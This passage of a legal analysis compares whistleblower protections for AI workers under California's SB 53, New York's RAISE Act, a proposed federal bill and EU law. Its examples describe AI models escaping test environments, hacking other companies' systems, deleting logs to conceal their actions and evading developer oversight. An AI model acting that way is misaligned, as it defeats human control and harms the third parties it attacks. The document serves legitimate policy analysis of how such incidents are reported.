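The channel has two weaknesses. An employee needs only a good faith belief to use it, but needs *reasonable cause* for that belief to bring a retaliation claim, so someone who sincerely but unreasonably reports a danger could lose their job for using the channel properly. The act also doesn't forbid a company from trying to find out who sent a report, which may be easy to guess if only a small safety team can use the channel.

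An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the penalty, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have imposed the same penalty for legitimate, independent reasons. Shifting the burden to the company helps the employee considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

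If an employee wins, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. The court can also issue a temporary injunction, for example to stop a dismissal, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. It must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. Since federal retaliation complaints can take years, temporary injunctions could be the most valuable remedy in the act.

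Its financial penalties are much weaker. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but only $10,000 for retaliating against the employee who reported that failure. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the employee could also win damages, which might deter a company more. But the new section doesn't specify what damages are available or mention equity as compensation. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. They recommend that whistleblower laws explicitly cover lost equity.

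### A model that leaves its test environment

Suppose an employee of a large frontier developer in San Francisco is running a cybersecurity evaluation. The model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, much as an OpenAI model did with Hugging Face. She tells her managers, who fix the flaw and decide to tell no one. Can she report the incident to the attorney general?

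She is almost certainly a covered employee, since her job is to assess this kind of risk. But her managers' silence may well be legal. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the company must report require actual harm, and nobody has been hurt. The fourth requires deception. If the model only exploited a badly configured network, the company did not have to report anything. If the model deleted logs to hide its actions, the company may have had to report it within 15 days, provided that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to provoke it.

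The company's own framework, which must describe how the company handles the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use, might help the evaluator more. If the company promised in it to pause testing after an escape and didn't, it violated the framework and therefore the law. The evaluator could also report a false public statement by the company, such as a claim that none of its models had ever escaped from a test.

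If she finds no violation, she has to rely on the danger. The model's conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk because the model evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The size of the harm is harder to show because one break-in did not injure 50 people, but the test is what the company's activities could foreseeably lead to. If the company plans to test stronger models behind the same defenses, she could reasonably argue that the next one might reach a hospital network or a power grid. The model's logs and its scores on other hacking tests would strengthen her case.

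SB 53 requires only that she have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so she doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. Some accounts of the law would discourage her unnecessarily. The San Francisco Public Press, for example, reported that it protects employees "only after the occurrence of harm". This mistake probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires harm but doesn't limit what a covered employee can report.

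An employee who honestly suspects both a danger and a violation should probably report both, because the federal trade secret immunity would not cover a report about danger alone.

If the company fires her three weeks later, citing poor performance, the timing would help her show that her report contributed to the firing. If she succeeds, the company would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. Ganz and Koch would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company penalizes someone within 90 days of a report. They also warn that employers may claim an evaluator who reports a danger to her manager is doing her job, not whistleblowing. Section 1102.5 explicitly rules out that argument for reports of violations, but SB 53's new section does not mention it.

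Small changes to the facts would leave her with much less protection:

- **The witness is a contractor.** Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, although someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. A third-party evaluator who saw the same escape would have no protection under either. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* considers this a serious omission, because outside evaluators are well placed to oversee models and don't have the same conflicting incentives as employees. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review the report, and this route gives a contractor no protection from retaliation.
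- **The recipient is a journalist or an outside evaluator.** The act protects neither disclosure, even in an emergency. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting disclosures to the public in American law, because there is no precedent for it, although they acknowledge that international best practice does so in urgent cases. An employee who wants an outside evaluator to examine the logs would have to rely on the attorney general to consult one.
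- **The likely harm is smaller.** If she thinks another escape could kill up to 40 people, she can't use the danger ground at all. She would need a violation of SB 53 or some other law. A break-in might well violate computer crime laws, but it is uncertain whether the developer would be liable for something its model did unexpectedly.

### The argument over the threshold

In the spring of 2025, a group of experts Newsom had asked to advise on AI policy published a draft report. It seemed to suggest that when a danger broke no law, people who reported it should be protected only if the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since each new policy would give employees something more to report. They recommended protecting anyone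 who reports what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger. A federal railroad law already protects good faith reports of hazardous conditions, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

SB 53 follows part of this advice. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger without pointing to a breach of law or policy, but other employees have to identify a violation. For large developers, that often means a breach of the company's own framework. If the framework is vague, those employees have less to report. The act limits this problem by requiring frameworks to address ten subjects, though it leaves most of the details to the company.

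An earlier draft of the bill protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope that LawAI described as close to ideal. Amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, removed the protection for contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that his group took the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. The final law did lower the casualty threshold, which in the earlier draft was a risk to more than 100 people.

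The best argument for a high threshold is that it limits the law to dangers that justify an exception to ordinary confidentiality. It may also spare a small state office hundreds of complaints about ordinary product flaws. The California Legislature's analysis called the bill "very light-touch", and a broader bill might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

But the threshold excludes some very serious dangers because it is based on the size of the possible harm and takes little account of its likelihood. An employee could not report a 90 percent chance of killing 40 people (36 expected deaths) on the danger ground, but might be able to report a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people (one expected death) if a court considered 1 percent a material risk. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that killed hundreds of people one at a time might never reach the threshold.

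Whether a danger counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 also depends on its type. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that can expertly guide terrorists in making conventional explosives, which are not among the weapons the act lists. The institute adds that an attack directed by a human is outside the definition, however large. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers an employee who learns that a model encourages emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. This is plainly a danger to public health but probably not a catastrophic risk under the act.

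Employees also have to estimate harms that nobody has seen before. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates the legal burden, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. But that may not reassure an employee deciding whether to risk their career.

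Concern about trade secrets does not justify so high a threshold. The act already limits who can receive a report, exempts reports from the state's public records law, and requires officials to consider secrecy and security before passing them on. A confidential report to the attorney general seems no more likely to expose a company's secrets when 40 people might die than when 51 might. Limiting who receives reports also protects those secrets much more directly than limiting which dangers the act covers.

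### The first year

There are no official figures yet on how many employees have used the law. The attorney general's first annual summary of employee reports and the Office of Emergency Services' first summary of critical safety incidents are due from January 1, 2027. Both will be anonymized and aggregated. No retaliation suit under the new section appears to have become public.

In its first year, the law failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, a gap that Wiener called a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. A broader duty to report incidents would also help employees, because any of them could then report the concealment of an escape like the one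 in the example as a violation.

In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could notice missing documents from outside the company, but it would take an insider or an investigator to find out whether OpenAI had done the assessments and what they showed.

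Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena he served on OpenAI in late September. He sued the company on November 15. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also called the company a public nuisance. These allegations concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so the case may not test the whistleblower provisions.

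It does show that the attorney general can act on a dangerous test when he believes a company has broken the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, although he can pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. This could change. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and in November the state announced its next steps toward mandatory standards. Each new binding rule would also give employees another violation to report.

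### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws.

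The RAISE Act relies on New York's existing whistleblower law to protect employees who report safety concerns. Unlike employees in California, they don't have to belong to a safety team or show that more than 50 people are at risk, and New York's law also covers contractors. If the escape had happened in New York, a contractor who had already told the managers could probably have reported it to a public body as a substantial and specific danger, even if the likely harm was well below California's threshold. The RAISE Act will also give New York workers more violations to report, such as a company's failure to disclose an incident on time.

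## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would let AI workers in every state report a serious danger that breaks no law, much as New York's law does. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House the same day. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, lists no action on the House bill since then. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, describes both bills as pending. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

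### What a worker could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, and workers don't have to belong to a safety team. It also applies to the use of AI, so a nurse could report a hospital's diagnostic software, as an engineer could a frontier model.

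A worker could report any of the following, and would need only a reasonable belief that it had occurred:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" when AI may create a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

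The bill would protect reports to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Lemoine gave documents to a senator's office, which would qualify. The bill would also protect reports inside the company to a supervisor or to anyone the worker reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. As Bullock and Arnold point out, it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

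The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which could leave a worker unprotected if their report contains trade secrets. Federal law already grants immunity for such reports, but only when they concern a suspected violation of law. The bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" but doesn't make it illegal, so a company could argue that the immunity doesn't apply. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

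### The danger standard

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees. A federal appeals court interpreted it in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case about a police chief who had warned about understaffing. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could arise only under speculative or improbable conditions did not qualify.

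If an internal evaluation shows that a model due for release next month can disable a power company's control systems, the danger is serious and close, and the test results are evidence that it is likely. A prediction that AI systems will escape human control in ten years describes a worse outcome, but one that is much further off and much harder to show to be likely. Bullock and Arnold therefore expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. The bill has no casualty threshold, however, so a probable danger to a few people could qualify.

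Unlike the older law, the bill includes the words about a failure to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete those words, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. The burden may be somewhat lighter than they suggest, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

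Read literally, the same words could also leave a worker's first warning unprotected. An evaluator who discovers a danger will usually tell a manager right away. At that point the company has not yet failed to respond to the danger, so it could punish the evaluator for the warning. A court might well reject this reading, since the bill is clearly meant to protect internal reports, but few employees would want to be the first to test it in court.

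The extra words have a sensible purpose, which is to exclude dangers that a company is already handling well. Developers regularly find dangerous capabilities in testing and fix them before release. But an agency can close the file on an unnecessary report, whereas an employee who misjudges the company's response could lose their job.

Under the Act, the evaluator in San Francisco whose model escaped its test environment would no longer have to show that a future escape might injure more than 50 people, and a contractor could make the same report. But because the evaluator's managers fixed the flaw, the company would argue that it had responded appropriately. She would have to reply that fixing one flaw was not enough if the company planned to test stronger models behind the same defenses. If the flaw could also have let a thief copy the model's weights, she could report a security lapse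 instead, regardless of how the company responded.

### From complaint to court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, under procedures that Congress wrote for aviation workers. The worker would have to show that the report contributed to the penalty, and the burden of proof would then shift to the employer, as under SB 53. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The option to sue would be an improvement for someone in the position of the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, who waited years for the department to finish investigating.

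A worker must file a complaint with the Labor Department before suing. The aviation statute allows only 90 days for that complaint, and the bill sets no different deadline. The bill separately bars lawsuits brought more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker learned or should have learned the key facts. A worker who relied on those longer limits could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the chance to sue.

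A worker who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. The department or court could add any other appropriate remedy. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not require the worker to go through arbitration, a private alternative to court, before seeking relief.

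### The defense bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, though they credit the amendment with extending protection to that group.

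It is unclear whether the amendment survived, because no public report appears to show that either chamber adopted it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) described a defense bill that the full House had passed and another that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. A month later, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that members were still pressing for changes. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

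*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's separate proposal for a system to report AI incidents within the Defense Department. The proposal would protect some disclosures, but it would not replace the Grassley-Coons amendment because it concerns the military's own use of AI.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much broader proposal on June 4, 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would regulate frontier developers nationally. Its whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's bill but changes what a worker can report.

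| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of federal law involving AI | Protected | Protected |
| Danger that breaks no law | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Protected only through a reference to the law for federal employees |
| Security lapse | Protected | No separate protection |
| Who is covered | Employees and contractors, current or former | The same |
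| Recipients, complaint route and remedies | As described above | Essentially the same |
| State AI laws | Left in place | Blocks state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models |

The draft's reference to federal employees' law could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how courts read it. The draft protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of that law, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If a court applied those paragraphs to private companies, AI workers could report a danger without having to criticize the company's response. They would also gain protection for refusing to break the law and for helping another whistleblower, which Gitau and colleagues find missing from Grassley's bill. But Congress wrote the paragraphs for government workers, and an employer could argue that nobody else can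 make a disclosure under them. If a court agreed, the draft would protect only reports of lawbreaking.

The draft would at least add federal requirements that AI companies could violate. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The draft counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. A large company that kept quiet about an escape like the one in the example would therefore find it harder to claim its silence was legal.

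In exchange, the draft would ban some state AI laws, for three years according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban could displace much of California's SB 53, including duties whose violation workers can now report. General whistleblower statutes such as California's section 1102.5 would probably survive, because they do not specifically regulate AI. Trahan's office presents the draft as raising the leading state protections to a national standard, but that description is hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of danger unless its reference to federal employees' law works as hoped.

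The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) described the draft as a way to gather comments before formally introducing the bill. It was still a draft in late August, and it appears not to have been formally introduced under that title by early December. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of imposing any strict requirements on companies. A separate whistleblower bill would avoid most of the dispute over such requirements.

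### Contracts that deter people before they speak

Grassley's bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to defeat a whistleblower's claim. But the company could still ask employees to sign one that appears to forbid every report, and some would stay silent because of it.

Gitau and colleagues propose to ban the agreements themselves, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does. Employers could not "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" a protected report, or keep any contract that a worker might reasonably understand as doing so. Most companies could comply fairly cheaply by adding a clear exception to their contracts and telling former staff about it. The word "discourage" is riskier, since a routine reminder not to discuss unreleased models might discourage a legitimate report.

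Enforcement would cost more than redrafting. The SEC can examine a company's contracts before anyone has complained, but Grassley's bill gives no agency a similar job. Unless Congress gave the Labor Department the power and staff to review contracts this way, the ban would depend largely on complaints from employees the contracts had intimidated.

### Testers whom the company does not pay

The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, which leaves out many of the people who test models most closely. Researchers at an independent organization may examine a model before its release under a partnership with the developer, but their own organization pays them. Gitau and colleagues note that these researchers could discover that a developer had reported their results selectively or set up a test in a way that understated the model's abilities. Although the developer can't fire them,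 it can cut off their access to the model.

One proposed fix would protect testers by covering anyone who is given access to a company's non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement with the company. These testers could go directly to federal court if a Labor Department complaint was unsuitable. Congress has made a similar fix to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary rather than the public company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covered contractors' employees.

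The remedies would need rewriting too. Doubling lost pay would give an unpaid tester nothing, so a useful remedy would have to include restored access. That could make developers more reluctant to give outsiders access, because ending a partnership would carry a legal risk. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a tester who breaks the terms of service can fairly lose access. A company should therefore remain free to end access for a documented breach or when an agreed testing period expires.

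This fix would still not protect independent researchers who test public models without an invitation. Covering them would be much harder, since a company would have to justify account suspensions to people it had never agreed to work with.

### Equity

The bill forbids discriminating against a whistleblower "in any other manner" during and after employment, which may cover a company's cancellation of vested shares. Gitau and colleagues think a worker could probably recover those shares. They are less sure about unvested shares, which courts have sometimes treated as too speculative to value. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a court recently held that stock options are not wages.

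Anthropic's engineers reportedly earn a median of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. At that median, doubling a year's lost pay would produce an award of roughly $557,000 if only salary counted, or about $1.1 million if equity were included.

Gitau and colleagues would explicitly add equity to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues want to add a sentence that counts taking back equity as retaliation. The second change would help an employee like Kokotajlo more, because OpenAI threatened to take back shares he had already earned. Neither change expressly covers exclusion from a tender offer, although a sentence on retaliation could easily include it.

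The main drawback is that the shares are hard to value. A private company's stock has no market price, so each side would hire experts, and the outcome could depend on whether the court valued the shares as of the dismissal or the judgment. The price in a recent tender offer would be a reasonable starting point. Larger awards would also make weak claims more attractive.

Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. It does not cover violations of state AI laws, so an employee could not rely on it to report a breach of SB 53. It also does not mention immigration status, although many AI workers depend on their employer to sponsor their visas. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosures if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger were serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch's guide for legislators, however, does not recommend this for American law.

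### Objections and unlikely supporters

As of mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen very little vocal opposition to the bill. But its wording gives employers reason for concern, because they can't easily know in advance whether a dispute over a product involves a "substantial and specific danger". Every business that uses AI would face that uncertainty, including many that have no safety researchers to ask.

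The bill could also encourage opportunistic claims. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could report a weak safety concern and later blame the dismissal on the report. The company would face the heavier burden of proof and might settle to keep a jury from seeing its internal tests. The reasonable-belief requirement would defeat some of these claims. The aviation procedures offer little further deterrent, since an employer can recover at most $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous complaint.

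Some of the proposed improvements would make this problem worse. Gitau and colleagues also favor the 90-day presumption of retaliation, which would reward people for reporting just before an expected dismissal. Adding equity to the remedies is easier to justify because it helps only workers who win their cases and repays something they lost.

Security is a particular concern with AI because a report might include a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. The bill would protect a worker who sent such a report to any member of Congress, but it has no rules for handling the material. SB 53, by contrast, requires officials to consider secrecy and security before passing a report on. Congress could reduce the risk by naming an office with secure systems and technical staff to receive reports, and by asking workers to leave out dangerous details that the recipient doesn't need.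 The bill could also prevent leaks, since it would protect workers who report that a company's defenses are weak.

Whistleblower protection has won over some people who usually oppose AI regulation. Bullock and Arnold report favorable reactions from Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, although both were responding to bills like SB 53, not specifically to Grassley's. Such a law is attractive because it doesn't delay a product or prescribe how to test it. A company complies by not punishing people who report lawfully.

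Obernolte is the most striking supporter, because he led the 2025 effort in Congress to block state AI laws. He may not support protecting every kind of report equally. The bill he introduced in 2025 expressly protects reports of dangers that break no law, but the draft he published with Trahan a year later defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law.

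## European law on reporting and on balancing secrecy against the public interest

European law sometimes protects an AI worker who takes a warning to the press, which neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal act would do. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law and, since August 2026, has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to a separate organization of 46 countries, treats some disclosures as free expression and can protect them even when they reveal nothing illegal.

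### Whom the directive protects, and for what

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires each member state to pass a law with certain minimum protections, which the state may exceed. Koivula and Koch write in a guide for AI workers that every member state had passed such a law by July 2025, but that the European Commission had found several of these laws deficient. Employees therefore need to know what their own country's law provides.

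The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and suppliers' workers. It also protects colleagues, relatives and anyone who helps with the report. An outside evaluator under contract to a developer would probably qualify, although SB 53 excludes them. The directive counts canceling a contract for services as retaliation, which could help an evaluator whose access the developer cuts off.

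The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the fields the directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection. "Breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording, as well as breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal them. The directive does not cover a danger that involves no breach of EU law, however serious the danger is. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the directive's scope.

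### From an internal report to a public one

The directive provides for three kinds of disclosure:

1. **Internal.** A company with 50 or more workers must run a confidential reporting channel. It has seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the person what it has done or plans to do.
2. **External.** Each country must designate authorities to receive reports, with the same seven days to acknowledge them and three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Workers may go to an authority without telling the company first, whereas New York's law normally sends them to a supervisor.
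3. **Public.** Article 15 protects a disclosure to the press or the public only under certain conditions.

One of these conditions is enough:

- The person reported to an authority, with or without an internal report beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
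- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

An employee whose managers ignore an internal report must still report to an authority, unless one of the other two conditions applies.

The 2024 "right to warn" letter asked for something similar but didn't define when a reporting process has failed. Article 15 sets a deadline and leaves the courts to judge whether the response was appropriate. An employee who publishes because they disagree with an authority's conclusion will therefore learn only afterward whether the law protects them.

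### Retaliation, secrecy and false reports

In a retaliation case under the directive, the worker has to prove only that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". SB 53 requires the employee to prove more than the directive does, but it also holds the company to a higher standard of proof.

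A person who makes a protected report is not liable for breach of secrecy, defamation or disclosure of trade secrets if they reasonably believe that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal a breach. This protection goes well beyond the American trade secret immunity, which covers neither contract claims nor disclosures to the press. Authorities may use the trade secrets they receive only as far as they need to for follow-up. No agreement can waive these rights, so a company could not have used exit paperwork like OpenAI's to stop a protected report. Former employees who only wanted to criticize the company's strategy would have needed protection under some other law.

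The directive also requires penalties for people who *knowingly* report or publish false information, and compensation for the damage they cause. Someone who makes an honest mistake on reasonable grounds keeps full protection. Someone whose belief is honest but unreasonable, as Lemoine's arguably was about LaMDA's sentience, loses protection but does not face these penalties. The rule is less useful against selective disclosure, because an employee who publishes only the one alarming transcript out of a thousand has published nothing false. A court might still doubt that the employee had reasonable grounds to think the transcript showed a breach.

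### Article 87 of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. Its Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. The article took effect on August 2, 2026. Before that date, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission warned potential whistleblowers that they had no legal protection if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the act. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) disagreed in part, arguing that the act is a product safety law and that the directive already covered such laws.

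The EU amended the AI Act just before the protection began. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus did not change Article 87 or its starting date, but it postponed most of the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as certain AI tools used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Workers who build those systems are now protected when they report breaches of these duties, but most of the duties do not apply yet.

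The postponement matters less to people who work on frontier models, because the act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The rules for the most advanced models require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since December 2, 2026, the Omnibus has also barred companies from putting on the market an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual pictures of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. An engineer in Europe who now found a flaw like the one Shane Jones reported at Microsoft might be able to report it as a breach of law if it allowed such pictures.

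### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers on November 24, 2025. AIWI calls it the world's first to specialize in AI. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises, including former employees, contractors and shareholders.

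A user can send a report and supporting documents in any EU language without giving a name. The AI Office can then ask questions through a secure inbox, and the user can answer them anonymously. This makes an anonymous report much more useful, since the office can ask which version of a model produced a result or how many times the tester ran it. According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all the reports, they need the user's consent before sharing information that could identify the user, and the office has committed to the directive's deadlines. AIWI gave some input on the channel's policies, so it is not wholly independent, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the protections work.

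An employer may still guess from a report's contents who sent it, but the directive also protects people who report anonymously if the employer later identifies them.

The office has two other channels, one for complaints about AI systems and one for companies that build products on another company's model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that both require names. An employee who picked the wrong channel could lose their anonymity.

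The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool or what came of their reports. The directive requires member states to submit each year any statistics they have on reports to national authorities, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office.

The legal protection for someone who reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority is also a little uncertain. The directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national ones, but Koivula and Koch expect the strongest protection to come from national authorities, which can pass a case on to EU bodies.

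### A model that escapes during testing

If an AI company's model escaped a test and broke into another firm's computers, and managers kept quiet about it, an employee in Dublin would probably be in a better position than one in San Francisco, where the silence may well be legal under California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as Kodama and Chen explain. If the company has signed the code and the break-in was serious, the Dublin employee has a good argument that the company violated its obligations by staying silent.

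The company's best defense is that the act does not apply. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into use. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from a model's internal use count. But a duty to assess a model's dangers would achieve much less if it began only at release. The employee has some room for error because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report falls within the directive.

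The Commission may soon have to take a position. In October 2026 its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that the requests concerned OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to know how many incidents there were and what the companies changed afterward. An insider could help the office check the companies' answers.

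The AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, even if the developer and the employee are both in California. The employee may use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI points out that she gets no European protection from retaliation, because that protection depends on whether EU law governs her work relationship. Citizenship is irrelevant, and Koivula and Koch write that a person who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract is protected.

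American law does little to fill the gap:

- California's section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not count.
- SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its recipients.
- The federal trade secret immunity does not extend to foreign officials.

AIWI suggests that she might qualify for protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders, but she would need to file a separate report. Her safest course would probably be to report to the California attorney general on one of SB 53's two grounds, and to consult a lawyer before sending anything to the AI Office. Anonymity would be her main protection in Europe, and leaving technical secrets out of her report would reduce her legal risk.

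Her employer may have promised her more protection. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have, commit not to retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it. The commitment, which Kodama and Chen quote, is not limited to people in Europe. She probably could not enforce it in court herself, but the Commission could treat a violation as evidence that the company was not following the code.

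The AI Office has its own reasons to want reports from California. The Omnibus lets the Office's officials inspect the business premises of companies whose AI systems the Office supervises, but only premises in the EU, and an American company's test logs may be kept elsewhere.

### The six criteria of Guja v. Moldova

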